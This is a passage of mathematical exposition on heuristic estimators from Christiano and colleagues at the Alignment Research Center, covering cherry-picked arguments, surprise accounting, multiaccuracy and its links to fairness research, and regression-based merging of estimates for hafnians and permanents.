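For example, suppose the estimator has proofs that a circuit outputs 1 on 30% of all inputs and on 10% of the inputs that begin with 0. It will then correctly estimate 50% for the inputs that begin with 1. But if no proof mentions any version of a circuit, the sum in the last step has no terms, so the estimate is 0.

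Neyman restricted respect for proofs to linear inequalities because if every possible value satisfies a linear inequality, so does their average. The average may not satisfy other kinds of constraint. Suppose we can prove only that a circuit's share is either below 1/3 or above 2/3. A sensible estimator that can't tell which case holds might still answer 1/2, even though 1/2 cannot be the true value.

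The third step is the weak point, because many sets of estimates usually satisfy the list and the algorithm returns whichever one it finds. Neyman calls the results "in some sense arbitrary". A less arbitrary choice is the centroid, the average of all the sets of estimates that satisfy the list. It is hard to compute exactly, but random sampling can approximate it.

Neyman showed that the centroid also has a fault. If we know only that the shares of three circuits, C₁, C₂ and C₃, lie between 0 and 1, the centroid puts each share at 1/2. A fourth circuit, C, is defined to output 1 exactly when the other three all do. Its share is at most the smallest of theirs and at least their sum minus 2. Both bounds hold for any three circuits, so they give no information about C₁. Yet when the estimator receives proofs of them, its estimate for C₁ rises from 1/2 to 14/25.

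The rise occurs because the centroid gives equal weight to every combination of four shares that satisfies the constraints. If C₁ has a share near 0, then C must too, which leaves few combinations. On balance, higher shares for C₁ allow more combinations, so they count for more. The same calculation puts C at 1/5, whereas treating the three circuits as independent would give 1/8.

Anyone who knows the algorithm can predict this rise before supplying the proofs. If the estimator worked out its own next answer for C₁, it would get 14/25 and so violate iterated estimation. The principle of unpredictable errors should catch this kind of fault. But a special rule that made the estimator return 1/2 as its estimate of that answer would remove this particular violation. So it matters whether respect for proofs blocks such rules.

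### Selected arguments

A further difficulty arises when someone chooses the arguments to push the estimate in one direction. Suppose Y is the sum of twenty terms, each either +1 or −1, with no apparent pattern. With no arguments, G should estimate 0. Let π⁺ be an argument that computes every term equal to +1 and none of the others. If there are nine such terms, G adds them up, treats the other eleven as zero on average, and returns 9, although the true sum is 9 − 11 = −2.

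Christiano and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an argument computes only the positive terms of a sum, and leave open what G should return. Perhaps G should simply add up the terms it receives, or perhaps it should detect that someone has cherry-picked them.

Under iterated estimation, G should not predict this rise. With no arguments, it must estimate G(Y | π⁺) as 0. The text of π⁺ is part of that expression, but the outer G is blinded to it. This blinding seemed harmless when the inner argument was a proof about an arbitrary digit, because someone who had not read the proof would have no reason to expect a rise or a fall. Here, someone who knows how π⁺ was chosen can predict the direction without reading it. About half of the twenty terms should be positive, so she expects G's estimate to rise to about 10.

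### How a Bayesian treats selected evidence

A Bayesian can account for selection if she knows how it works. The Monty Hall problem is the usual example. A car is behind one of three doors, and a contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens one of the other two doors to reveal a goat, choosing at random if both hide goats. Suppose he opens door 3. He was certain to do so if the car is behind door 2, but had only a 1/2 chance of doing so if it is behind door 1. Door 2 is therefore twice as likely as door 1 to hide the car, so their probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. Crossing out door 3 and giving each remaining door a probability of 1/2 ignores how the host chose which door to open.

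The tempting answer to the Monty Hall problem, 1/2, violates the law of iterated expectations. The contestant starts with a probability of 1/3 for his own door. If he simply crosses out the door the host opens, he will end up at 1/2 whichever door that is, so he can predict the rise in advance. The correct probability for his own door stays at 1/3.

If the host instead opened door 2 or 3 at random and happened to reveal a goat, 1/2 would be right. The host would also have a 1/3 chance of revealing the car, which would drop the contestant's probability to 0, so the average would still be 1/3. In general, crossing out the excluded possibilities gives the right answer when whoever provides the information was equally likely to provide it under each remaining possibility.

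In the sum of twenty terms, a Bayesian who knows that π⁺ lists every positive term will infer that all the others are −1. If the list has k terms, her estimate is k − (20 − k), or 2k − 20. For nine terms this gives −2, which is correct, and before she sees the list, the expected value of her estimate is 0. Suppose instead that she sees only one positive term, picked at random from all the positive ones. An estimator that ignores how the term was selected would return 1. The Bayesian learns only that the terms are not all −1, which was almost certain anyway, so her estimate rises from 0 to about 0.00002.

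G cannot reason this way from π⁺ alone, because it isn't told who chose the argument or why. In the 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues concluded that reliable estimates from untrusted arguments would require beliefs about how someone selected them, and that an estimator that makes no assumptions about selection cannot capture such reasoning. Someone could give G a proof that the nine listed terms are the only positive ones, but finding that proof would normally require computing the whole sum.

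Selection also makes self-trust look less attractive. In this example, one argument would raise G's estimate to 9, and another, which lists only the negative terms, would lower it to −11. Suppose G has a proof that it would estimate 9 after also reading π⁺. Respect for proofs and iterated estimation together require it to estimate 9 immediately. But almost any sum of this kind has arguments in both directions, so the existence of one is hardly any evidence about the sum.

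### How far selected arguments can push an estimate

An appendix to the 2022 paper gives increasingly severe versions of this problem. With a million terms of +1 or −1, the sum has a standard deviation of 1,000, but someone who reveals only the positive terms can push G's estimate up to about 500,000. The estimate recovers only once G has computed a large fraction of the terms.

With infinitely many terms it may never recover. Let each f(x) be +1 or −1 with no pattern, and consider

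f(1) + f(2)/2^(2/3) + f(3)/3^(2/3) + …

If the signs behave like coin flips, this sum is finite with probability 1, and its variance is only about 3.6. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity, and the negative terms to minus infinity. However many terms G has already computed, someone can still push its estimate as high or as low as they like by supplying more terms of one sign.

One possible remedy is a debate, in which one side looks for arguments that raise the estimate and the other for arguments that lower it. Christiano and colleagues show that this can fail when one side's arguments are more efficient. Suppose each f(x) is 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, so that it still averages zero. In a sum of thirty such terms, we expect ten to be 2 and twenty to be −1, for a total of 0. If the sides take turns revealing one term each, the estimate after ten turns each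 is 20 − 10 = 10. In this finite sum, the second side can then reveal its remaining ten terms, returning the estimate to 0. In the infinite sum above, with these new values of f(x), the second side never catches up, and the estimate grows without limit although the true value is finite.

The problem remains even when the quantity has proven bounds. Christiano and colleagues construct a quantity that must lie between −1 and 1, essentially by clamping the infinite sum to that range. Selected arguments can still move the estimate back and forth between roughly −0.99 and 0.99 forever.

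These results matter because the 2022 paper aimed for a G that, once given a formal version of a convincing argument, such as the one for the number of twin primes, would stay close to the right value whatever other arguments people supplied, including misleading ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the failures are limited to "poorly behaved" quantities, and they still regard G's estimate as reasonable when nobody has cherry-picked the arguments. They write that a subtler version of the problem would call the whole project into question if it affected arbitrary quantities. Even the present version affects some ordinary problems. Among twenty random digits, typically about ten are 5 or more, and these average 7. Someone who revealed only those digits would raise the estimate of the sum from 90 to about 115.

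### Surprise accounting

If G cannot detect whether somebody has selected its arguments, another option is to be more careful about which arguments we give it. The 2024 paper suggests doing this with surprise accounting, which measures the quality of an explanation in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* defines the total surprise as the surprise of the explanation itself plus the surprise that remains in the fact once we have the explanation. The surprise of the explanation is how many times something in it happened to work out for no apparent reason. The best explanation has the lowest total.

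The worked example is a logic circuit with eight inputs that always outputs TRUE. Its upper and lower halves use the same inputs, and a final OR gate combines them. With no explanation, each output of TRUE is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is 1 bit, so the total surprise over the 256 possible input combinations is 256 bits. The table shows how this total falls as the explanation accounts for more of the circuit's structure.

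| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so noticing the final gate adds one bit to the total and removes almost 150. Noticing the pattern of NOT gates adds another 15 bits and barely lowers the total. But together with the pattern of AND and OR gates, it shows that the lower half always outputs the opposite of the upper half, so one of the two must be TRUE and nothing is left to explain. This last explanation is a proof, while the second and third are only heuristic arguments, but the method scores all of them on the same scale.

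Surprise accounting discourages explanations that merely list results. If we explained the circuit by checking all 256 inputs, each check would remove one bit of surprise about the circuit but add one bit to the explanation, so the total would still be 256 bits. Each term listed in an argument like π⁺ would likewise add to the surprise of the explanation. Short arguments that identify a real pattern therefore score better than long lists of selected results.

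Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this method would not prevent cherry-picked arguments from misleading G, though it would help people or a search algorithm find better arguments to give G. The method also needs a known fact to explain, such as the circuit's constant output. For the digit sum, the answer is what we are trying to estimate, so we can measure how much surprise an argument adds but not how much it removes.

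## Can unpredictable error be defined as an average over many problems?

The objections to iterated estimation and error orthogonality both arise because G has to estimate its own output. Christiano and colleagues tried replacing the outer G, which estimates the error of the inner one, with an ordinary average. This means running G on many similar expressions and checking whether its errors average zero, rather than asking whether G estimates its error on a single expression to be zero. They call this approach objective and the original one subjective.

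The average requires a probability distribution D over expressions. For the digit sum, suppose that D produces sums of twenty independent digits, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. The estimator that assumes 7 for every digit returns 140 each time, while the true sums average 90. It met both subjective conditions because it also estimated its own error at zero, but the average uses its actual errors instead of that estimate. A special rule for expressions that contain G doesn't help either, because D produces no such expressions.

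Arguments also have to change, because the proof π₁₀₁ concerns a single square root and can't be applied to a whole distribution of sums. Christiano and colleagues therefore treat an argument as a program that G runs on each expression it is given. For the digit sums, a program might compute the first digit.

### Accuracy with respect to a predictor

Let f be an estimator, and let X be a predictor, which is any number that we can compute from the expression. Then f is X-accurate over D if

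E[(Y − f(Y)) · X] = 0,

where E is the average over expressions Y drawn from D. (Y and X must have finite average squares.) Three versions of the condition matter here.

- 1-accuracy: X is always 1, so the errors average zero.
- Self-accuracy: X is the estimate f(Y), so the errors are uncorrelated with the estimates when they also average zero.
- Multiaccuracy: f is X-accurate for every X in some set S.

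For a heuristic estimator, f(Y) is G(Y | Π). 1-accuracy then requires E[Y − G(Y | Π)] = 0, which is iterated estimation with the outer G replaced by an average. Self-accuracy is the counterpart of error orthogonality. It requires

E[(Y − G(Y | Π′)) · G(Y | Π)] = 0

whenever Π′ contains Π, so that no estimate from fewer arguments helps predict the error of an estimate from more. The match is not exact, because the second factor in error orthogonality can be an estimate of any quantity, whereas here it is always an estimate of Y.

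Christiano and colleagues call G X-accurate if some short set of arguments makes it so and it remains so whatever arguments we add. "Short" means that running the arguments takes at most polynomially longer than computing X. Without this limit, the arguments could make G compute Y exactly.

The new conditions detect both faulty digit estimators. After receiving the first digit, one switches to an estimate of 4.8 for each remaining digit, so its estimates average 95.7 instead of the correct 90, and it is not 1-accurate. The other overreacts to the first digit. Its estimates have the correct average, but the average product of its error and its estimate is −16.5, so it is not self-accurate.

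The estimator that ignores its arguments and always returns 90 still passes, because its errors average zero, and so do its errors multiplied by 90. To exclude it, we need another predictor, such as the first digit. The estimator's errors multiplied by the first digit average 8.25, so it fails. How strict the accuracy condition is therefore depends on how many predictors we include.

### An example with two coefficients

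Christiano and colleagues illustrate the definitions with expressions of the form 2c₁ + 3c₂, such as 2 · 0.7 + 3 · (−5). The coefficients c₁ and c₂ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). These sums are too simple to need estimating, but their averages are easy to work out: c₁, c₂ and c₁c₂ all average 0, and c₁² and c₂² average 1.

The estimator 3c₂ leaves out the first term, so its error is 2c₁. This error averages zero, so the estimator is 1-accurate. The error times the estimate is 6c₁c₂, which also averages zero, so the estimator is self-accurate. But the error times c₁ is 2c₁², which averages 2, so the estimator is not c₁-accurate. The table compares it with four other estimators.

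| Estimator | Average error | Average of error × c₁ | Average of error × estimate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 13 |
| 3c₂ | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 2c₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 2c₁ + 6c₂ | 0 | 0 | −18 | 9 |
| 1.5 + 1.5c₂ | −1.5 | 2 | 0 | 8.5 |

Accuracy in this sense does not measure closeness to the truth. Always guessing 0 passes and fails the same tests as 3c₂, but its mean squared error is more than three times as large. The estimator 2c₁ passes every test in the table but has a larger mean squared error than 3c₂, which fails one. The last row shows that self-accuracy does not imply 1-accuracy, much as error orthogonality does not by itself imply iterated estimation.

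### What accuracy guarantees

Christiano and colleagues prove that f is X-accurate exactly when adding a multiple of X to f cannot lower its mean squared error. The proof uses the same algebra as the earlier correction of a predictable error, with true averages in place of G's estimates.

If e is the error Y − f(Y), the best multiple of X to add is c = E[eX]/E[X²], which is zero exactly when f is X-accurate. (If E[X²] is zero, then X is zero with probability 1, so f is X-accurate and adding multiples of X changes nothing.)

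For the estimator 3c₂ and the predictor c₁, the best c is 2. Adding 2c₁ gives 2c₁ + 3c₂, which is exactly right. Self-accuracy means that we cannot improve an estimator by multiplying it by a constant. The estimator 2c₁ + 6c₂ is not self-accurate, because multiplying it by 0.55 lowers its mean squared error from 9 to 0.9. But the result, 1.1c₁ + 3.3c₂, is no longer c₁-accurate, which shows that correcting an estimator for one predictor can mean it is no longer accurate for another.

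If f is accurate for several predictors at once, adding a weighted sum of them to f cannot reduce its mean squared error. Let L be any such sum. The error e times each predictor averages zero, so eL does too. The mean squared error after adding L is therefore E[e²] + E[L²], which is at least E[e²].

The guarantee covers only weighted sums. Suppose Y is c₁² − 1 and the estimator always returns 0. Its error averages zero, and so does its error times c₁, because the positive and negative values of c₁ cancel. The estimator is therefore accurate with respect to 1 and c₁, even though anyone who knows c₁ can compute the error exactly. The projection law is stronger, because it makes a Bayesian's error uncorrelated with everything she can compute from her information, including c₁².

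Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, had already studied what happens when the predictors include every function that an efficient algorithm can compute. The motivating example is a bet on whether the number on a passing car's license plate, 7614829, is prime. Few people can settle this in their heads. But the prime number theorem, together with the observation that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide the number, puts the probability below one in four. (In fact it is 271 × 28,099.)

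Kosoy calls an estimator optimal if no polynomial-time algorithm has a noticeably lower mean squared error over a given distribution. Under suitable conditions, this is nearly equivalent to its errors being uncorrelated with every polynomial-time function. Optimal estimators share many properties with expected values, such as linearity and, under suitable conditions, calibration. Kosoy also proved that a version of these estimators exists for every problem if the algorithm may receive a short string of advice. The proof gives little help in building one, because the advice is the best program of limited length.

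### Merging estimates by regression

An estimator only needs to add the right multiple of a predictor to be accurate with respect to it. With several predictors, the multiples must be chosen together, so Christiano and colleagues describe multiaccuracy as a constraint on how G merges arguments. In the digit sum, for example, G has to merge an estimate of 90.5 from π₁₀₁ with one of 94.5 from π₁₀₄, and the right answer is 95.

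Ordinary least-squares regression gives a general method. Given estimates A₁, A₂, …, Aₘ, it chooses the weighted sum β₁A₁ + … + βₘAₘ that has the lowest mean squared error over D. At the minimum, adding more of any Aᵢ cannot help, so the merged estimate must be accurate with respect to each of them. This gives one equation for every i:

β₁E[A₁Aᵢ] + … + βₘE[AₘAᵢ] = E[YAᵢ].

For the digit sums, let A be the estimate based on the first digit and B the estimate based on the fourth. If we use only these two, regression gives each a weight just above 1/2. With A = 90.5 and B = 94.5, the merged estimate is about 92.5, little different from their average. But suppose we also include the estimate of 90 that G makes before it has any digits. The weights are then 1, 1 and −1, and the merged estimate is

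90.5 + 94.5 − 90 = 95.

A and B are each the starting estimate of 90 plus a correction for one digit. Adding them counts the 90 twice, so regression subtracts it once. The mean squared error is 156.75 for either estimate alone, about 152.6 when two estimates are merged and 148.5 when three are merged.

Regression also makes G self-accurate. The merged estimate's error times each Aᵢ averages to zero, so the error times any weighted sum of the Aᵢ also averages to zero. The merged estimate is one such sum, and so is the estimate G would produce by merging any smaller set of the same arguments. Other estimators can be accurate with respect to the same predictors, but only the regression estimate is a weighted sum of them.

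The merge of A and B without the constant shows that accuracy is not transitive. This merge is A-accurate, and A is 1-accurate, but the merge is not 1-accurate because it is too high by about 0.05 on average. Christiano and colleagues give a simpler example. Let Y be standard normal, and consider Y + 1 as an estimator of Y, so that its error is always −1. It is Y-accurate, because the error times Y is −Y, which averages zero. The estimator Y is 1-accurate, because it makes no errors, but Y + 1 is not. We therefore cannot assume that a merge is accurate in the ways its input estimates are, so every predictor we care about has to enter the regression directly.

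To find the weights, we need the average product of every pair of estimates, and of each estimate with Y. These averages are covariances when the estimates and Y all average zero. Ten arguments require 55 averages for pairs of estimates, including each estimate with itself, and ten for the estimates with Y. These are easy to calculate for digit sums, but can be intractable to compute exactly for harder expressions.

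Sampling from D does not always help. Suppose two arguments both lead to the same estimate, a product of n independent standard normal numbers. The product of the two estimates has mean 1 and variance 3ⁿ − 1. For n = 20 the variance is about 3.5 billion, so we would need about 350 billion samples to reduce the standard error to 0.1.

### Multiaccuracy and fairness

The term "multiaccuracy" comes from research on algorithmic fairness, where the average is over people instead of expressions. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) considers a lender that predicts how likely each applicant is to repay a loan. The lender might give everyone in a disadvantaged group the same low probability, which harms the members who would repay. A basic safeguard is to choose a collection of groups and require the average prediction in each to be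 close to the average true probability. For each group, this is X-accuracy with a small tolerance, where X is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else.

Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, allowed X to be any function with values between −1 and 1, and designed an algorithm that corrects an existing predictor. A learning procedure looks for a function that correlates with the predictor's errors. If it finds one, the algorithm adjusts the predictions and searches again, until it finds no correlation above a chosen threshold. The idea is the same as adding cX to an estimate, but the algorithm rescales the predictions instead.

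Hébert-Johnson and colleagues explained why zero average error within groups is not enough. Suppose everyone in a group has a 50% chance of repaying a loan, but the lender predicts 100% for half of them and 0% for the rest. The average prediction is right, but the lender has treated people with the same chance of repaying differently. These predictions are not calibrated, because only 50% of the people with a prediction of 100% will repay. They also fail self-accuracy, because the average product of error and prediction is −1/4 rather than zero. Calibration is generally the stronger condition, because it requires the errors to average zero at each value of the prediction, whereas self-accuracy allows errors at different values to offset each other.

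A lender's predictions can be calibrated within a group and still be unfair. If half of the group will certainly repay their loans and the other half certainly won't, predicting a 50% chance of repayment for everyone is calibrated. Multicalibration requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection. If the people who will repay are one of those groups, the lender must predict 100% for them.

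Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, worked out how much these differences matter when someone turns the predictions into yes-or-no answers. If the best rule in a collection is right 90% of the time, rounding the predictions of any predictor that is multiaccurate for that collection gives answers that are right at least 80% of the time. If the best rule is right only 75% of the time, a correlation of 1/2 with the outcomes, the guarantee falls to 50%. They construct a case with that correlation in which no rule based on the predictions alone does better than chance.

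If the predictor is also calibrated over the whole population, rounding does at least as well as the best rule in the collection. Combining multiaccuracy with calibration takes little more computation than multiaccuracy alone, while full multicalibration takes considerably more. Self-accuracy is weaker than calibration, so these results suggest that a heuristic estimator could meet ARC's objective conditions and still leave much of the available information unused.

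### The choice of distribution

All of these conditions depend on D, so the same estimator can be accurate over one distribution but not over another. Suppose c₁ and c₂ in the earlier example have a correlation of 1/2 instead of being independent. The average product of error and estimate for 3c₂ is then 3, so 3c₂ is no longer self-accurate, and the best multiple of c₂ is 4c₂. For the expression 2 · 0.7 + 3 · (−5), whose true value is still −13.6, the estimate based on c₂ changes from −15 to −20.

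Christiano and colleagues consider this perhaps the greatest limitation of the approach, because the choice of distribution seems arbitrary. G is supposed to estimate a particular expression from a particular set of arguments, and neither determines which other expressions belong in the average.

The choice of distribution has a clearer basis in fairness research. Kim and colleagues suggest that the distribution should reflect the real population or give more weight to groups that have suffered discrimination. The mathematical reason for the second option is that giving a group more weight tightens their bound on the error rate within that group. Some mathematical problems also come with a distribution. For example, if we are testing whether the number on a license plate is prime, we can average over the plates in use. Kosoy's definition includes the distribution in the problem, so it does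 not need to specify where the distribution comes from.

When an expression is a formula with numbers filled in, we can also use the presumption of independence. If we know no reason to connect the numbers, it is natural to draw them independently, as Christiano and colleagues do with c₁ and c₂. Every result in the table of estimators would be the same for any other independent distributions with mean 0 and variance 1, because the calculations use no other property of the bell curve.

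Twin primes are harder because they belong to many families of problems. We could average over all gaps h, counting prime pairs x and x + h for a random h. Since x + h is nearly unrelated to x, the simple estimate N/ln²N is about right on average. It is far too high for odd gaps, where there is at most one pair, and too low by a factor of two on average for even gaps. If we average over even gaps only, 2N/ln²N is about right. For a gap of exactly 2, the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture implies a factor of about 1.32 instead of 2. Each estimate is approximately 1-accurate over its own family, and 1-accuracy gives no reason to prefer one family to another.

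This is the reference class problem again, with families of expressions in place of groups of people. The narrowest family contains only the expression we want to estimate, and 1-accuracy over that family requires the exact answer. We also cannot avoid choosing a family by demanding accuracy over every distribution, since G would then have to give the exact answer for every expression.

A Bayesian also starts from a distribution, her prior, and the laws of conditional expectation hold for any prior. One could likewise give G a distribution along with its arguments and judge its estimates relative to that distribution. Christiano and colleagues accept that a background distribution may be useful "as a crutch", but they want a definition that doesn't need one. ARC later returned to random instances.

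## How hard is it to combine estimates and keep their errors unpredictable?

Christiano and colleagues tried merging estimates by regression on two problems whose exact answers are infeasible to compute. In the first, the regression weights depend on average products that are also infeasible to compute. In the second, the weights are easy to find, but the merged estimate can be negative even though the true value cannot.

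### A sum over pairings

The first problem is to find the expected value of the product of n random variables Z₁, …, Zₙ. The variables are jointly normal, meaning that every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve. Each has mean zero, and we know the covariance Σᵢⱼ of every pair. This is a simple case of estimating the average output of a circuit that adds and multiplies numbers. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so only the multiplications are difficult.

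A theorem published by Leon Isserlis in 1918 gives the exact answer. For four variables it is

E[Z₁Z₂Z₃Z₄] = Σ₁₂Σ₃₄ + Σ₁₃Σ₂₄ + Σ₁₄Σ₂₃.

Each term corresponds to one way of dividing the four variables into pairs. As a check, if all four are the same standard normal variable Z, every covariance is 1 and the sum is 3, which is the expected value of Z⁴. For any even n, the answer is the same kind of sum over all pairings, called the hafnian of the covariance matrix, and for odd n it is zero.

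Four variables have 3 pairings, twenty have about 655 million, and a hundred have about 3 × 10⁷⁸. Some methods are faster than adding up the terms one by one, but according to *Using Gaussian Boson Samplers to Approximate Gaussian Expectation Problems* (2025), the fastest known exact algorithm still takes time proportional to n³2^(n/2), which is on the order of 10²¹ steps for a hundred variables. Nobody knows an efficient way to approximate the hafnian to within a chosen percentage, even when no entry of the matrix is negative.

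A natural way to estimate the sum is to add up only some of its terms. This can be quick even when we add a huge number of terms. Suppose we split forty variables into ten groups of four and use only the pairings that stay within the groups. Each group has three pairings, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, but we can compute their sum by multiplying ten sums of three terms each. Christiano and colleagues consider all partial sums that we can build by adding sums that have no pairing in common and multiplying sums that involve different variables.

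### Why the overlap determines the weights

To define accuracy, Christiano and colleagues draw every covariance independently from a standard normal distribution. (The variances on the diagonal don't affect the answer, so they make these large enough for the matrix to be a valid covariance matrix.)

Any two different pairings differ in at least one pair of variables, so the product of their terms contains that pair's covariance exactly once. That covariance is independent of the rest and averages zero, so the product averages zero. The square of a single term is a product of squared covariances, each of which averages 1, so it also averages 1. The average product of two partial sums is therefore the number of pairings they share.

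So every partial sum is 1-accurate and self-accurate. Its error consists of the terms it leaves out, which are uncorrelated with the terms it includes.

For four variables, write P, Q and R for the three terms, and suppose we have two estimates, A = P + Q and B = P + R. Each contains two pairings, and they share one. The average of A² is therefore 2, as are the averages of B², AY and BY, while the average of AB is 1. If the merge is β₁A + β₂B, the regression equations are

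2β₁ + β₂ = 2 and β₁ + 2β₂ = 2,

so both weights are 2/3. The table compares this merge with some simpler ones.

| Estimate | Weight on P | Weight on Q | Weight on R | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A + B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of A and B | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2/3 A + 2/3 B | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Adding the two estimates counts P twice, and averaging them gives Q and R only half their weight. Regression finds the best compromise between the two. More generally, if two sets each contain s pairings and share k of them, both weights are s/(s + k). The weight is 1 when the sets share no pairings and approaches 1/2 as they become identical, so we need to know k to find it.

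### Counting the overlap

We can count the overlap between two short lists of pairings by comparing them. But Christiano and colleagues proved that computing the overlap is #P-hard when compact formulas describe exponentially large sets. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm can do this.

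The proof turns logical formulas into sets of pairings. Consider

(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃).

Six of the eight true-or-false assignments to this formula's variables satisfy both clauses, since only "all true" and "all false" fail. Counting the satisfying assignments of such formulas, with any number of three-part clauses, is a standard #P-hard problem.

Each of the six variable occurrences in the formula gets its own four indices, for a total of 24. Each group of four can be paired up in three ways, and the proof uses one to represent "true" and another to represent "false". It then builds two sets of pairings.

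- The first set requires each variable to have the same value wherever it occurs. It contains one pairing for each assignment, or 2³ = 8.
- The second set requires each clause to be true, but lets the same variable have different values in different clauses. Seven of the eight combinations make a clause true, so this set contains 7² = 49 pairings.

A pairing in both sets represents a consistent assignment that satisfies every clause, so the overlap is 6. The same construction works for any formula of this kind, and the partial sums for both sets are quick to compute. An efficient method for finding overlaps would therefore also count satisfying assignments efficiently.

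An efficient method for finding the regression weights would do the same. In this example, the equations 8β₁ + 6β₂ = 8 and 6β₁ + 49β₂ = 49 give weights of about 0.275 and 0.966. Someone who knew the weights but not the overlap could rearrange the first equation to get 8(1 − β₁)/β₂ = 6, the number of satisfying assignments.

This result concerns the worst case. The overlap is easy to calculate for many pairs of sets, and the hard pairs in the proof come from logical formulas that nobody would use to estimate a hafnian. But a heuristic estimator is supposed to accept any arguments, including awkward ones.

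The proof also covers only merges that are weighted sums of the two estimates. In the example with four variables, A + B − P is exactly right and therefore accurate with respect to everything, but it is not a weighted sum of A and B. Some other formula might also give an accurate merge without computing the overlap. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no efficient algorithm can find such a formula for every pair of partial sums of this kind. They also make a stronger conjecture, that no efficient heuristic estimator is both self-accurate and accurate with respect to all of these partial sums. It is stronger because an argument given to an estimator could include advice on merging it with others. They doubt that such advice would help, since the estimator would seem to need it for every pair of arguments.

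### Approximate merges

An estimator might not need the exact weights. Christiano and colleagues call an estimator f approximately accurate with respect to X if the root-mean-square size of the best correction of the form cX is at most a small fraction ε of f's. They allow the algorithm to use random numbers and to fail with a small probability δ.

Their algorithm estimates the overlaps by sampling.

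1. It calculates the size of each set exactly, adding sizes where the formula adds sets and multiplying them where it multiplies sets.
2. For each two sets, it repeatedly draws a random pairing from the smaller one and checks whether the larger one contains it. The fraction of successes gives an estimate of the overlap.
3. It converts the overlaps into correlations between the estimates and keeps sampling until these are precise enough.
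4. It runs the regression with the estimated correlations.

The precision required in the third step depends on σ, the smallest singular value of the correlation matrix, which measures how close the estimates are to redundant. σ is zero if one estimate is a weighted sum of the others. For two estimates with correlation r, σ is 1 − r, so it is 1/2 in the example with four variables. The number of samples grows as 1/σ⁴, so halving σ requires sixteen times as many samples.

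This is a problem because σ can be extremely small. If two sets of 59,049 pairings differ in only one pairing each, σ is 1/59,049 and 1/σ⁴ is about 10¹⁹. Christiano and colleagues use an example like this to show that their algorithm can take exponential time.

With only two estimates, however, the problem is easy to avoid. When σ is tiny, the two sets nearly coincide, so we can keep the larger one and ignore the other. The best correction using the ignored estimate then has a relative size of at most σ, which is small enough if σ is below ε. If σ is above ε, sampling is feasible. The difficulty therefore arises with three or more estimates, which can be redundant as a group even when no two are alike. For example, if P, Q, R and S are four terms of a larger hafnian, then P + Q and R + S have the same total as P + R and Q + S, but no two of these four estimates share more than one term.

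Ridge regression is a standard remedy for nearly redundant predictors. It adds a penalty for large weights, which keeps small errors in the correlations from having large effects. Christiano and colleagues believe that, however small σ is, it would produce a merged estimate that is approximately accurate with respect to every input estimate in a reasonable time. But they think this estimate might not be approximately self-accurate.

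The paper requires self-accuracy because otherwise an estimator that returned noise could pass the test. The definition compares the correction with the size of f, so an estimator that returned enormous random numbers would pass for any X, since any useful correction would be small by comparison. Such an estimator fails self-accuracy, because multiplying its output by zero would improve it.

An exact regression merge is always self-accurate, but in an approximate merge the weights multiply any small correlations that remain between the estimates and the error. Suppose two estimates have weights of 1,000 and −1,000, and their average products with the error are 0.01 and −0.01. The average product of the merged estimate with the error is then 10 + 10 = 20. Exact merges can require weights that grow exponentially with the number of estimates, and approximate merges need larger weights as ε shrinks.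 Whether an efficient algorithm can always avoid this problem is an open question.

### Three estimates of a permanent

The second problem is to estimate the permanent of an n × n matrix. To compute it, we choose one entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiply the chosen entries, and add up these products over all possible choices. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), there are two choices, so the permanent is 1 · 4 + 2 · 3 = 10. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts some of them, which makes it easy to compute. Computing the permanent is #P-hard, even when every entry is 0 or 1.

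The permanent of an n × n matrix is the sum of n! products, so it equals n! times their average. Christiano and colleagues derive three estimates of this average by presuming independence in different ways.

The row estimate treats the choices of column in different rows as independent, so the average product is the product of the row averages. In the example these are 1.5 and 3.5, so the estimate is 2 · 1.5 · 3.5 = 10.5. This is also the average permanent of all the matrices we could get by shuffling each row separately. Half of them have a permanent of 10 and half 11.

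The column estimate does the same for columns. The column averages are 2 and 3, which gives 2 · 2 · 3 = 12.

The matrix-sum estimate treats every choice of row and column as independent. It uses the average of all the entries, 2.5, and gives 2 · 2.5² = 12.5. It is the crudest of the three because it allows several entries from the same row or column.

### Merging them by regression

This time Christiano and colleagues draw every entry of the matrix independently from a standard normal distribution. Finding the weights is no longer a problem, because there are simple formulas for them. For the row and column estimates of an n × n matrix, both weights are nⁿ/(nⁿ + n!), or 2/3 when n is 2. In the example, the merged estimate is

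2/3 · (10.5 + 12) = 15.

This is further from the true value of 10 than any of the three original estimates. But a large error on one matrix doesn't show that the merge is wrong, because regression minimises the average squared error over the whole distribution. For 2 × 2 matrices, that average is 2/3 for the merge and 1 for the row or column estimate alone. Only one in sixteen of these matrices has four positive entries. When all four are positive, the row and column estimates are often both close to the permanent, so two thirds of their sum tends to be about a third too high.

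The weights depend on the distribution of the entries. If the entries had a mean of 3 and a variance of 1, both weights would be almost exactly 1/2, and the merged estimate for the example would be about 11.3.

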